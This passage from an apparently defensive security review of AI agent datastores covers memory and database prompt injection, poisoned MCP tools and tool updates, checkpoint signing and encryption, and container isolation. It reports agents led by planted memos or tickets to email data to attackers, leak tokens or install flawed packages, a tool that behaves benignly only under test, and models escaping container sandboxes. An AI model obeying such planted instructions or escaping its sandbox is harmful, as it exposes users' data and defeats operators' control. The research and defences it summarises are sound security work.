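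In a statement on 11 March, McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no sign that the researcher or anyone else without permission had seen clients' data or confidential information. According to CodeWall's timeline, McKinsey closed all the unprotected endpoints on 2 March, the day it acknowledged the report, which supports the claim of a quick fix.

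The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. CodeWall mostly counts what its agent could have reached, while McKinsey's statement addresses only whether anyone actually accessed client information. CodeWall does say its agent saw a real employee's identifier, but McKinsey's statement does not cover employee data or the prompts.

CodeWall also says that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", which is too strong. The web server may log the request, and the database may log the change. But changing a prompt does not alter program files or start an unusual process, so a company that monitors only for those signs could miss it, particularly if it keeps no version history of its prompts.

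### Trend Micro's research on agents with databases

Lilli's attackers would have had to change a prompt, but stored customer data can also steer an agent. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes Pandora, a test agent that the security company Trend Micro built to answer questions from a database. The model turns a user's question into a SQL query, the program runs it, and the model summarises the results.

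Park used misleading examples in a question to make the model write a query for restricted employee records. Bound parameters can't prevent this, because the attacker has influenced the model that writes the whole query. Park also describes an attack through stored text, in which a customer puts an instruction in a field such as delivery notes. When a customer service representative later asks the agent about that customer's purchases, the model receives the instruction with the purchase record. If the service can send email, the model may send a phishing message to the representative's colleagues instead of writing a summary.

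A vector store, which finds text by similarity of meaning, can spread such an instruction to many users. Park explains that an attacker could save an entry with a title similar to questions other people are likely to ask. The agent would then retrieve that entry for users who had no contact with the attacker.

SQL injection can help an attacker get such text past a filter. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a flaw in Anthropic's reference MCP server for SQLite, which inserted user input directly into SQL statements. In the example, customers submit support tickets through a web form, and a safety filter checks pending tickets. An attacker submits a ticket that makes the database create a second one containing an instruction for the model. The second ticket is already marked as open, so the filter doesn't check it. When the support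 agent reviews open tickets, the model follows the instruction and emails a customer file to the attacker.

Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025. Anthropic had archived the project on 29 May and replied that the report was "out of scope", so it planned no patch. Developers had copied the project more than 5,000 times by then, but Anthropic had labelled it an example not meant for production use, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how many companies were at risk. Trend Micro advises developers who still use the code to bind values and block multiple statements. Binding will help only if the model or program that writes the query passes the ticket's text separately from the SQL.

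Trend Micro published further experiments in 2026 under its TrendAI brand. In the first case in *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, a support agent used Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, which was supposed to be read-only. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) had already disclosed a way around that limit. The server accepted several statements at once, so a query could end the read-only transaction and start one that allowed changes. TrendAI's researchers put instructions in a support ticket, getting the agent to copy login tokens and API keys from a private table into a comment that the customer could read.

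In the second case, a ticket led an agent to encrypt every customer's email address with the database's cryptographic functions. The researchers needed seven versions of the text to make the attack reliable, then reproduced it on six models. In the third case, hidden text in a passport image made an agent copy other customers' passport details into the attacker's record. The researchers tested 200 versions of that text on 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some data in response to at least one version. This shows that the weakness is common, but not how often a typical attempt would succeed.

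TrendAI concludes that in all three cases "no new code was introduced". The attacker supplied text, and the agent used tools it already had. However, the first two attacks made the database run SQL commands that served the attacker. The damage in these demonstrations stayed inside the database, but PostgreSQL lets its most privileged accounts start programs on the server. If an agent used such an account, a support ticket could therefore lead to remote code execution, even if the agent had no separate tool for running commands.

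TrendAI also says the attacks violated no policies, but the agent in the first case broke the MCP server's read-only rule. If the server had enforced the rule properly, that part of the attack would have failed even though the model followed the attacker's instructions.

### A measured attack on LangGraph with SQLite

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested how often an instruction in one session makes an agent act in a later one. The agent used LangGraph and stored its memories in SQLite. Leong gave each session a new conversation identifier, so checkpoints did not carry over the earlier conversation. The instruction therefore had to survive in the agent's separate memory or be retrieved again from its documents.

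Each attack took four sessions. In the first, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules in a document collection and save them. The attacker had placed two documents in the collection, including a false compliance memo that required the agent to forward all outgoing email to an outside address. Two sessions of unrelated work followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email. The attack succeeded if the agent sent an email to the attacker in any session.

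Leong tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, with no defence and with each of six defences. Each combination had 40 attack runs and 40 control runs, making 5,040 runs across all combinations. The agent saved the attacker's rule in all 2,520 attack runs. Two models behaved differently in repeat tests, so the last column leaves them out.

| Defence | Attack success, all nine models | Attack success, seven models |
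|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Remove irrelevant parts of the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Check the user's request for attack patterns | 88.9% | 100% |
| Check retrieved documents for attack patterns | 88.9% | 100% |
| Have a small language model judge retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Add security rules to the system prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
| Remove the tool that reads saved memories | 11.1% | 0% |

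The first two defences checked only the user's request, which was harmless. The next two checked the malicious memo but did not flag it. A larger judge of about 7 billion parameters also missed it in a later test. Three leading hosted models each flagged the memo in all 50 of their trials and wrongly flagged none of the harmless documents, but Leong tested them only on individual documents, not as part of a working agent.

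Removing the memory-reading tool worked because the model could no longer retrieve the saved rule. But some models found the original memo again by searching the documents. In separate tests on Amazon's hosting service, three models did this, and the attack succeeded in 13, 22 and 39 of their 40 runs. In another experiment, Leong removed both memory reading and document search from two OpenAI models in the final session, and neither sent anything to the attacker in 905 runs. An operator who wants to block a poisoned memory therefore has to consider every tool that could return the same text.

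Removing these tools also takes away the benefit of memory. A less drastic defence let the agent read its memories but first removed forwarding instructions and any email address the user had not supplied. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% on the three models for which Leong could draw a conclusion. Leong warns that an attacker could probably defeat this filter by disguising the address.

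These percentages do not estimate the risk to a typical LangGraph application. Leong chose models that had already proved vulnerable and used a collection of only three documents, so the agent almost always saw the malicious ones. The user also explicitly asked the agent to save whatever rules it found. The models ran at a setting that makes their output nearly repeatable, so 40 identical results are much weaker evidence than 40 independent attacks. Still, several plausible defences failed completely against one ordinary-looking memo.

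### Why a result of zero can mislead

Leong also made 410 runs on 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using a simpler program instead of LangGraph. Seven models sent data to the attacker in at least nine runs out of ten, and another eleven did so less often. Newer versions were not always safer. GPT-5 sent data in one of ten runs, but GPT-5.1 did in all ten.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually saved the attacker's address but never emailed the attacker in 40 runs each. They sent almost no email because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong then supplied the content and asked them to send the message, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6. A test that used only the first request would therefore have missed GPT-5.4's vulnerability.

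A programming error made an earlier version of the study falsely reassuring in a similar way. The test program saved a placeholder instead of the attacker's rule, so the model had nothing harmful to follow later. GPT-5.1 sent nothing to the attacker in ten runs with the error, but the attack succeeded every time without it.

In the system prompt, Leong explicitly told two models from the same company not to follow forwarding instructions from memory. GPT-5.1 obeyed the prohibition in all 50 runs, while GPT-4.1 mini forwarded the email in all 50. An operator who switches to a cheaper model could therefore lose this defence even if the prompt stays the same.

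### Poisoned memories in coding agents

Leong's agent could leak data but had no tool for running commands. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing code execution by studying Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that can run commands on a user's machine. The researchers placed instructions directly in the agents' memory files, as an attacker who can already change stored records could do. The model would receive the same text whether it was stored in these files or in a database.

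One instruction told the agent to install an old version of a common Python package with known security flaws. Another told it to add code that reads and prints the user's private login key to every new program file. The third told it to recommend a particular credit card. The user's requests mentioned none of these actions. The table shows how often each instruction worked in ten trials.

| Model | Install the flawed package | Add code that prints the key | Recommend the card |
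|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 0% | 100% |

The package result is the closest of these to remote code execution, because text in a memory made the agent run an installation command the user had not requested. The package was genuine, so the researchers did not show an attacker's own program running. A malicious package could run code during installation, but the models might have been less likely to install one with an unfamiliar name.

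GPT-5.2's score of zero for the package is also misleading, because the model did not treat the instruction as an attack. In an example from Gadgil and colleagues, it copied the instruction into the main file that Codex loads at the start of every session, then told the user to install the package. The user could have completed the attack by doing so, and the instruction would also have reached later sessions.

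Refusing an instruction does not remove it from memory either. Claude Opus 4.7 never added the code that prints the key, but in two-test sequences it left the instruction in the file every time. A less resistant model might follow it later, for example if the user switches to a cheaper one. Claude Haiku 4.5 added the code in 60% of first tests and 100% of second tests. The rate apparently rose because the first test had left a program file that already contained the code.

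The two studies' results seem to conflict on how easily an attacker can plant a memory. The open-weight models Leong tested saved the malicious rule every time, but Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to make their agents overwrite memory files with outside content. Leong's user had asked the agent to save rules, and the agent had a tool for doing so, which probably explains much of the difference. An attacker who can write to the datastore can plant a memory directly, without getting the agent to save it.

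### What memory defences cost

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. One reason is that many of them look for instructions in tool output. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain in *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) that an agent may instead load a poisoned memory into its system prompt, where models are trained to give instructions more weight.

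Das and colleagues attacked an email assistant, testing it with four kinds of memory. A single malicious email planted an instruction for the assistant to follow when the user later discussed a sensitive subject such as tax or health. An automated search improved the wording for each target. Even after 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% on GPT-5-mini, depending on the kind of memory.

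The most effective defence labelled every memory saved after the assistant had read outside email. If the assistant later loaded a labelled memory, or read the inbox, the program blocked it from sending anything for the rest of that session. No attack succeeded against this rule, but the assistant could no longer read a message and reply to it without help from the user. A less restrictive rule stopped the assistant from saving memories after it had read the inbox. This reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 5%, but the assistant also lost useful details from those sessions.

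The labelling rule does not rely on the model recognising an attack, so it is more dependable than a warning in the prompt. But Das and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot write to the memory store directly. Someone who could forge or alter a row could presumably label a malicious memory as safe, and the program would then let the assistant send email after loading it.

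## Signing and validating what the agent loads

The labelling rule that Das and colleagues tested works only if nobody can change the labels. The manager's approval in the expense agent's checkpoint has the same weakness. In both cases, the program needs evidence about the record that doesn't come from the record's own contents.

Before using a record, a loader should check who wrote it (its origin) and that nobody has changed it since (its integrity). It should also check that the record belongs to the right customer and conversation (its identity), since a genuine record may belong to another. It should confirm that the version is current, unless someone has asked for an old one, and that the content is something the program is prepared to accept. Cryptography can establish origin and integrity and can help with identity and version, but it can't determine whether the content is acceptable.

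### Authentication codes and signatures

A message authentication code is a short tag that a program computes from a record and a secret key. The program stores the tag beside the record, recomputes it when loading the record, and rejects the record if the two tags differ. An ordinary hash would not be enough, because an attacker who changed the record could compute a new hash. HMAC-SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit tag that is impractical to forge without the key.

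Checking a tag requires the same key as making it, so every program that can verify a record can also forge one. Public-key signatures avoid this. The signer keeps a private key for creating signatures and gives everyone else a matching public key for checking them, so an attacker who copies the public key from a server can't use it to forge a signature. However, the server must get the public key from a source the attacker can't change, or the attacker could supply a false record together with a false key.

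### One tag and five attacks

Suppose a service runs the expense agent for two companies, North and South, and keeps both companies' checkpoints in one database. Each time the agent saves a claim, the server computes:

tag = MAC(key; tenant, record identifier, version, body)

For one checkpoint, the tenant is North, the identifier is claim-17 and the version is 4. The body is the saved bytes plus the label the serializer uses to choose a decoder. If the server left out the label, an attacker could send genuine bytes to the wrong decoder. The server also has to mark where each field ends, for example by writing its length first. If it only joined the fields, claim-17 at version 4 and claim-1 at version 74 would both produce "claim-174".

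| What the attacker does | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Adds a forged row to the query's results | The attacker can't compute a tag without the key |
| Edits the amount in a stored body | The body no longer matches the tag |
| Gets North's valid row loaded for South | The tenant field, if the server takes the tenant from the user's login |
| Puts version 3 back in place of version 4 | The version field, if the server knows the latest version from somewhere else |
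| Sends input that the application saves and tags | Nothing in the tag |

A tag would have stopped the forged checkpoint in the LangGraph chain, even with the unsafe loader, if the server refused rows without a valid tag. If developers add tags to an existing application but accept older, untagged records for a while, an attacker can leave the tag out during that time. Tagging all existing records once and then refusing any record without a valid tag is safer, although this also gives a valid tag to any record an attacker has already altered.

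When the server checks a row's tag, it should use the tenant and identifier it expected to receive, not the values in the row's own columns. If an attacker copies North's row and changes its tenant column to South, the tag no longer matches. But the attacker may instead leave the row unchanged and make South's query return it, as the injected "or" could do in the Redis checkpointer. A server that recomputed the tag from the row's own columns would accept that row, because everything in it is genuine.

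Replaying an old record is harder to stop. Suppose the agent saved version 3 after the manager approved the claim and version 4 after paying it. If an attacker restores version 3, the agent resumes at the payment step and may pay again. The tag on version 3 is still valid because the server computed it. To reject version 3, the server needs a record of the latest version number outside the database, because the attacker could delete version 4 or reset a counter stored in the database. Keeping that record requires an extra write at every save. LangGraph also lets developers replay old checkpoints on purpose, so a check that rejects old versions needs an exception for authorised replays.

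The attack in the last row succeeds because the tag shows only that the server saved the record, not that it wrote everything in it. If an employee puts a malicious dictionary into a claim, the server adds it to the state and computes a valid tag. LangGrinch and the flaw in LangGraph's JSON fallback both involved records that the application itself had saved, so signing would have stopped neither. Signing also wouldn't stop an attack through a memory that an agent saves after reading a malicious web page. Developers have to handle these cases by escaping user input when saving it and restricting what the loader accepts.

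### Verify first, then deserialize

The server must check the tag against the raw bytes before any decoder reads them, because the command in Porat's chain ran during decoding. The tag therefore has to be somewhere the server can read it without decoding anything, such as in its own column or at a fixed position before the body. If the tag were inside the MessagePack data, the server would have to run the decoder to find it.

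The type allowlist should stay strict even when a tag is valid. According to GitHub's advisory on the MessagePack loader, an attacker might compromise "a trusted component" that writes checkpoints instead of changing the checkpoints in the database. That component would then tag the attacker's bytes with the real key. The advisory calls checkpoint stores "integrity-sensitive" but does not mention signing.

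### Who holds the key

An agent saves checkpoints and memories as it works, so the running server has to hold the key that signs them. Signing protects these records from someone who controls only the database, but someone who can run code on the server can read the key or have the server sign whatever they like. If they copy the key, they can keep forging records even after the operator fixes the original flaw, until the operator replaces the key.

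The signing key must be stored outside the datastore it protects. For example, if an operator kept it among the environment variables in LiteLLM's settings table, an attacker might be able to read it through SQL injection and forge records with valid tags.

Tool definitions, system prompts and workflow graphs usually don't change often, so a company can sign them in a separate release process. A developer proposes a change, a colleague reviews it, and a machine that users can't reach signs the result with a private key. The running servers have only the public key, which they use to check the signature. An attacker who takes over one server can turn off the check there, but can't create a tool that the other servers will accept.

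A release key also helps against stolen logins. If Open WebUI's loader had required a signature from a release process, an attacker with a privileged account could still have saved code, but the loader would not have run it.

Signing is less convenient for users, because a release process would make them wait for a review. Currently, an Open WebUI user with the right permission can write a tool in the browser and use it immediately. A company could avoid the wait by having the web application sign whatever an administrator saves, but that would effectively put the signing key back on the running server, and an attacker with a stolen administrator login could again add a malicious tool. Signing therefore works well for a fixed set of company tools but poorly for a platform whose main attraction is that users can write their own.

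### Encrypted checkpoints in LangGraph

Some encryption modes can detect changes to a record, as an authentication code does. Plain encryption hides the record but doesn't reliably reveal changes to it. Authenticated encryption also produces a tag, and decryption fails if the data has changed. LangGraph uses the PyCryptodome library, whose manual page *Modern modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers* gives an example that decrypts and verifies in one call. The tag also covers a header that stays readable, where a developer could put the tenant, identifier and version.

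LangGraph does not encrypt checkpoints by default. LangChain's *Checkpointing* lists the ordinary serializer as the default and describes EncryptedSerializer, a wrapper that developers can put around it to add encryption. Agent Server is LangChain's software for hosting LangGraph applications. Its operators can turn on encryption by setting a key in the variable LANGGRAPH_AES_KEY, according to LangChain's *Add encryption at rest*. LangChain recommends this built-in option for most deployments.

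Both pages refer to "AES" or encryption in general without naming a mode. Programs can use AES with or without authentication, so a developer who wants protection against changes should confirm that the installed version uses an authenticated mode.

If it does, an attacker can't edit an encrypted checkpoint or create a new one without the key, but they may still be able to move or replay existing ones. LangChain's *EncryptedSerializer* describes a wrapper that converts an object to a format label and bytes, then encrypts the bytes. This interface doesn't give the wrapper the tenant, the conversation or the latest version number, so it can't tie the encrypted data to any of them. An old checkpoint, or a valid one copied from another conversation that uses the same key, should therefore decrypt normally.

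The loader must also refuse unencrypted checkpoints. LangChain's *Encryption*, the reference for a beta feature that lets developers write their own encryption, recommends accepting unencrypted values in JSON fields. Its example decrypts values that begin with a certain prefix and returns all others unchanged. This lets an operator start encrypting without converting old data, but it also lets anyone who can write to the database store a plaintext value that the server will accept. An operator can test their checkpoint loader by giving it an unencrypted checkpoint. If the loader accepts it, an attacker who can write to the database can forge a checkpoint without the encryption key.

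Separate keys for each customer don't solve the problem of moved records in LangChain's basic example. Agent Server stores the tenant's name in plaintext beside the encrypted data and uses it to choose the key. If someone moved North's checkpoint and its stored tenant name into South's conversation, the server would presumably choose North's key and decrypt the record.

A more advanced example uses Amazon's encryption library, which binds the tenant's name to the encrypted data so that nobody can change one without the other. LangChain describes this as tenant isolation, but the name travels inside the encrypted package, and the example's decryption function discards the name without checking that it matches the tenant who made the request. A developer could close this gap by adding that one check.

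Agent Server also leaves some fields in plaintext, including the identifiers of conversations and checkpoints, the step number, and the user's permissions. LangChain advises developers to do the same with fields that control access, such as the record's owner. Encrypting the rest of the record doesn't protect these fields from changes. A separate tag over the whole row would protect them while still letting the server search them.

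### Proposals to sign tool definitions

An agent that uses MCP gets its tool definitions from MCP servers, which may belong to other companies. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) points out that the protocol gives the agent's program no way to verify who wrote a definition or whether it has changed. The paper proposes an extension called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface.

Under this proposal, the tool's provider signs a definition that contains its name, description, input and output formats, version and required permissions. The agent's program checks the signature with the provider's public key, asks the user to approve the tool, and saves the approved version number and a hash of the definition. The program asks for approval again if the version number goes up, or if the definition changes while the number stays the same. The public key might come with the program itself,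 from a trusted registry, or through a system of certificates.

Signing a tool would stop an attacker from passing off their own tool as another company's, unless they had stolen that company's private key. It is weaker against replay, in which an attacker brings back an older signed version with a known flaw. Bhatt and colleagues leave it to each program's policy whether to allow an older version, and their simplified sample code logs a warning and then approves it.

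The proposal is also weaker than it appears against providers who change a tool after approval. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that a user has approved. The provider later changes the code on its server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial information, but keeps the same name and version. The proposed signature covers the tool's definition but not its code. A definition may also include a hash of the tool's API contract, which describes the requests and responses the tool supports, but the provider can change what the code does without changing the contract. The agent's program would then receive the same signed definition and have no reason to ask the user to approve the tool again.

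The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have not adopted signed definitions. The protocol's index of final and accepted proposals, with entries up to 5 October 2026, contains none with a title about signing tools. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) is another proposal, submitted as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It would add signed tool definitions, signed messages and replay protection without changing the core protocol. Sharif revised the draft on 21 August 2026, and it expires in February 2027. Anyone can submit such a draft, so its submission is not evidence that the organisation supports the idea.

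### Approval that outlasts the code

In November 2026, *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues) tested what happens when a tool's code changes after approval. The tests used seven agent frameworks: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose.

The researchers first installed a harmless tool that tidied text formatting. They then replaced it with an update with the same name, description and input format. The new version still tidied text, but each time it also did one of three things the user had not requested: it sent a file of fake credentials to a test server, placed an order through a test service, or overwrote a research note. In all seven frameworks, the tool could keep its earlier permissions after the code changed.

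In the main comparison, the hidden action succeeded in all but 2 of 2,100 tasks, and the agent still gave the user the correct text in 99.6% of them. The headline success rate is lower, at 97.6%, apparently because it includes tests with other models and tools. When the researchers instead put the malicious request in the updated tool's description, the attack succeeded in only 20.2% of tasks, because it depended on the model making an extra call.

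A rate near 100% is unsurprising because code inside a tool runs whenever the agent calls that tool. Kan and colleagues wrote the tools and configured the permissions for the experiment, so the figures don't measure how common malicious updates are. More importantly, none of the frameworks tied its permission to the code. Some required the user to confirm individual calls, but the confirmation applied to the call rather than the code, and the user would have seen the same tool name as before.

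The attacker in this study controlled the tool's updates. Someone who can edit a tool's source code in a datastore could carry out the same attack without publishing an update. Open WebUI's loader already detects when the stored code differs from the code it last ran, but it then runs the new code.

Kan and colleagues argue that approval should apply to the particular code that someone reviewed. The framework therefore saves a hash of the code and everything it depends on with the approval, then computes the hash again before each run. If the hash has changed, the tool loses its permission until someone reviews the new code.

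An operator using this approach should keep the approved digests outside the tools' datastore or sign them, because an attacker who could change both the code and its digest would defeat the check. The loader also has to run the same bytes it hashed. If it fetched the code again after the check, an attacker could replace the code between the two fetches.

The method doesn't work for a tool on another company's server, because the agent's program can't access the code there. The method would not have detected the change to Bhatt and colleagues' wallpaper tool if its code ran remotely. For such tools, the operator can only limit what data the agent sends and what the agent does with the reply.

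The main drawback is that every update, even a routine correction, needs another review. One shortcut would be to skip the review when the new file closely resembles the old one. Kan and colleagues tried this with a standard measure of file similarity on 40 legitimate updates and 3 malicious ones. A limit strict enough to block all three malicious updates also blocked 22 legitimate ones, while a limit that allowed every legitimate update blocked only one malicious update.

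Automated review worked better, but only on readable code. Cisco's MCP Scanner, using a language model, rejected 98.3% of the malicious updates. After the researchers disguised the code with PyArmor, which developers also use to protect commercial software, the scanner rejected only 6.7%, and the attack succeeded in 85.0% of tasks. NVIDIA's SkillSpector rejected all three disguised malicious tools, but it also rejected all 20 legitimate updates disguised the same way. For a company's own tools, refusing any code that a reviewer can't read seems a reasonable restriction, since the company's developers rarely need to hide code from their colleagues.

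The researchers also ran tools in an isolated environment and monitored their behaviour. This caught all 30 malicious runs, even with disguised code, and raised no false alarms in 30 harmless ones. But a variant that could recognise the test environment did nothing malicious there and carried out the attack in normal use. A digest cannot detect such a variant either. It only ensures that the server runs the code that passed review, even if the review missed a problem.

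### Schema validation

A schema specifies which fields a record may contain, what type each must have, and which values are acceptable. For an expense claim, it could require a positive amount below the company's limit, a currency from a fixed list, and no other fields. After verifying the tag, the loader decodes the record into plain text, numbers and lists, checks the result against the schema, and only then builds any objects.

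Validation catches some malicious input that the application itself has saved and signed. For example, it would reject a claim with an extra field that names a Python function. An operator who uses only remote MCP servers could use a schema that accepts a network address but has no field for a command, so a stored entry could not start a program on the gateway.

The loader should apply the schema every time it loads a record, because checking records only when users save them would leave the same gap as in LiteLLM's logging settings. The schema should come from the program's code or a signed release, because an attacker who can edit the schema can make it accept anything.

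Schemas are much less useful for records that contain free text or code. A schema can require a system prompt to be text of a certain length, but a malicious prompt can meet that requirement. A schema that requires a tool's source code to be text would accept any Python program. Even a strict schema for expense claims would accept a change from $90 to $900 if both amounts were under the limit.

MCP tools already have schemas, which describe the input a tool accepts and the output it returns, but not what its code does in between. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have approved a proposal that bases these schemas on JSON Schema 2020-12, a widely used standard. The schemas also come from the same server as the tool, so a malicious provider can write one that its own tool satisfies.

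Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied such tools on a large scale in *MalTool*. They used language models to write code for 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including stealing credentials, deleting files and adding false records to an agent's memory. Each working example cost between 1.3 and 3.3 cents on the four commercial models they give prices for. They then inserted the code into 5,727 real tools, which could still work as advertised. The detection programs they tested, including VirusTotal and Cisco's scanner, missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

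The developer of such a tool could sign it with their own key, and the signature would be valid. A trusted developer whose computer had been compromised could sign one without knowing it. As Kan and colleagues put it, hashes and similar evidence "certify which code runs, never what it does". A signature is still useful after someone discovers the attack, because the operator can find every other tool signed with the same key and stop using all of them.

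## Separating stores, limiting privileges and detecting changes

LangGraph's default serializer adds no authentication tag to checkpoints, and Open WebUI runs whatever source code it finds in its tool table. An operator who can't add signatures has to make records harder for an attacker to control and limit the damage a malicious record can do. These measures are also useful alongside signatures, because a malicious record can have a valid signature.

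### Building queries safely

Suppose the expense agent has a history page where employees search past runs by step or source. The program should bind the search value as a parameter and keep the employee's choice of field out of the query text. It can look up the choice in a short list that links each option to a field name written in its own code, then use that name in the query instead of the text the browser sent. If the choice isn't on the list, the program returns an error. OWASP recommends this kind of mapping and warns that validated text isn't necessarily safe to insert into a query.

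Each query needs its own list, because a name that is safe in one query can cause harm in another. Users also should not control every valid field. If the history page accepted user_id, an employee could search for a colleague's runs without injecting anything. The server should set that field from the employee's login.

The program also has to check types as it runs. It can convert a result limit to a whole number and reject the request if the conversion fails. For a sort order, OWASP suggests converting the user's choice to true or false and having the program choose the matching SQL keyword.

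Escaping special characters is a weaker defence. OWASP strongly discourages relying on it because the rules differ between databases and it may not stop every injection. LangGraph's SQLite store used to escape quotation marks by hand, but according to OSV it switched to bound parameters in the same release that fixed the checkpointer. The advisory also recommends that developers search their code for filter keys that come from users. Removing those keys would have protected an application even before the update.

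### Separate accounts for definitions and data

Lilli's system prompts shared a database with its users' searches. Records that only staff edit need different permissions from those that an agent writes all day. The expense agent's operator could set up these database accounts:

| Account | Tool definitions, prompts and graphs | Checkpoints and memories |
|---|---|---|
| Release process | Read and write | No access |
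| Running agent | Read | Read and write |
| History page | No access | Read, through a limited view |
| Change monitor | Read | No access |

A view is a stored query that shows an account only part of a table. The table of users and permissions needs the same protection as the definitions.

How well two stores are separated depends more on permissions than on location. Two tables in one database can be well separated if different accounts write to them, because an injected query has only the permissions of the connection it uses. Separate databases add little protection if they share an administrator password. Code running on the server is harder to contain than an injected query, because it can use every database password the process holds.

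The database itself should enforce these limits. If TrendAI's support agent had used a database account without write permission, it probably could not have copied login tokens into the customer's ticket, even after a query ended the read-only transaction.

Separation is harder on a platform like Open WebUI, where users write tools in the browser and the application needs permission to save them. An operator could move the editor into a separate service with its own account, but this would probably require changing the software.

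### What a read-only account does not stop

Porat's forged row needed only read access, as does stealing keys. The injected queries that Clark recorded against LiteLLM tried to read tables of secrets, not change them. LiteLLM needs the table of hashed keys to check a caller, but not the provider credentials or environment settings. If it had checked keys through a separate database account with access only to what the check requires, the injection should not have reached the other secrets. Dholakia and Jaffer say the practical impact depended on database permissions and what the operator had stored.

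### Which component reads the record

Whether a record is dangerous can depend on how it is read. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) distinguishes opaque reads from exposed reads. In an opaque read, a trusted program examines the record and returns only a limited result, such as an error code or a hash. In an exposed read, the contents reach something that can act on them, such as a language model, a configuration loader or a workflow engine.

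Zha and Wang studied agents that keep their state in files, but the distinction also helps explain the attack on LangGraph. A page that lists past runs needs only their metadata, but LangGraph's history function also rebuilt each run's full state. If the page had read only the metadata, the forged row would have added a false line to the list without running a command.

An application that needs the full state can fetch it in two steps. The first query returns only checkpoint identifiers. The second looks up each identifier with bound parameters and returns only checkpoints that belong to the logged-in user. An attacker who forges a row in the first result can then supply an identifier but not the bytes that reach the loader. This approach requires extra queries and doesn't help if the attacker can write to the table.

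Zha and Wang's defence framework labels files that may contain an attacker's text and keeps them from the model while the agent can take risky actions, such as sending messages or running commands. The agent can't change the files that define its identity and rules. New memories go into a holding area, and the framework loads them only after a program has checked their format, source, scope, authority and lifetime. When the model has read outside material, such as a web page, the framework blocks risky actions or asks for approval.

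In tests on one framework, this defence blocked every attack chain the researchers had demonstrated, while still letting the agent read files, update its memory and send authorised messages. Ordinary permissions were less effective. The malicious text still persisted in the agent's files when the researchers turned off messaging, and it still spread to other agents when they turned off file writing. Turning off both stopped the attack but also prevented normal work.

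The result is encouraging, but Zha and Wang don't report how many trials they ran or how much delay the checks add. Like Das and colleagues, they assume that the attacker can't change the stored records directly.

### Running tools away from the server's secrets

An operator can also limit what a malicious tool can reach. Suppose the expense agent has a tool that converts currencies. The agent could send the amount and the two currencies to a worker in a separate container, which has its own files and processes but shares the host machine's operating system kernel. The worker has no database password or model provider key, and it can connect only to an exchange-rate service. An attacker who replaced the tool's source code could make it return a false rate, but could not steal those credentials from the worker or send data directly to their own server.

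n8n, an open-source platform for automating workflows, offers a useful comparison because it supports both arrangements. Its users can write JavaScript or Python for a step in a workflow, and a component called a task runner executes it. In internal mode, the runner is a process on the n8n server and uses the same operating system account as n8n. In external mode, it has its own container. n8n's *Set up task runners* warns that in internal mode, anyone who can edit a workflow could potentially read the database, the encryption key and stored credentials. n8n's developers have deprecated this mode from version 3.0 and plan to remove it.

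n8n also restricts Python code with a sandbox inside the runner, and three advisories in the first half of 2026 describe ways to escape it. In January, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) reported that an attacker could take over the whole n8n instance in internal mode, but could run code only in the runner's container in external mode. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* makes much the same comparison for a flaw published in February. In June, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) described another escape that let an attacker run code in the runner's container.

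The container limited the damage from the first two flaws, but it didn't isolate users from each other. According to NVD, an attacker using the February flaw might affect other tasks on the same runner. An operator could use a new container for each customer or each run, though starting each one takes time. n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends a container image without a shell, an unprivileged user account and a read-only file system with a small temporary folder. Another rule stops code from reading the files that expose environment variables.

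Moving tools to a separate container would not have isolated Porat's command, because LangGraph's loader runs in the agent's main process. That process needs access to the datastore and a model, but the operator can make its credentials less useful to an attacker. If the process reaches models through a gateway such as LiteLLM, it can use a virtual key with a spending limit instead of the provider's own key. The gateway then needs strong protection because it holds the more valuable credentials.

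Containers are also a weaker barrier than many developers assume. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) added a known weakness to each of 18 container set-ups and told language models to break out. In the first round, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts, but never at the two hardest levels. Later, with a token budget 40 times as large, Claude Mythos Preview escaped from every set-up at least once in five attempts.

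These figures suggest that an attacker with a capable model can find configuration mistakes and missing updates cheaply. They don't estimate the risk to a well-maintained server, because the researchers had added the weaknesses and nobody was monitoring the containers. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker containers as insufficient. They cite guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that recommends, at a minimum, running the container inside a virtual machine, which has its own kernel.

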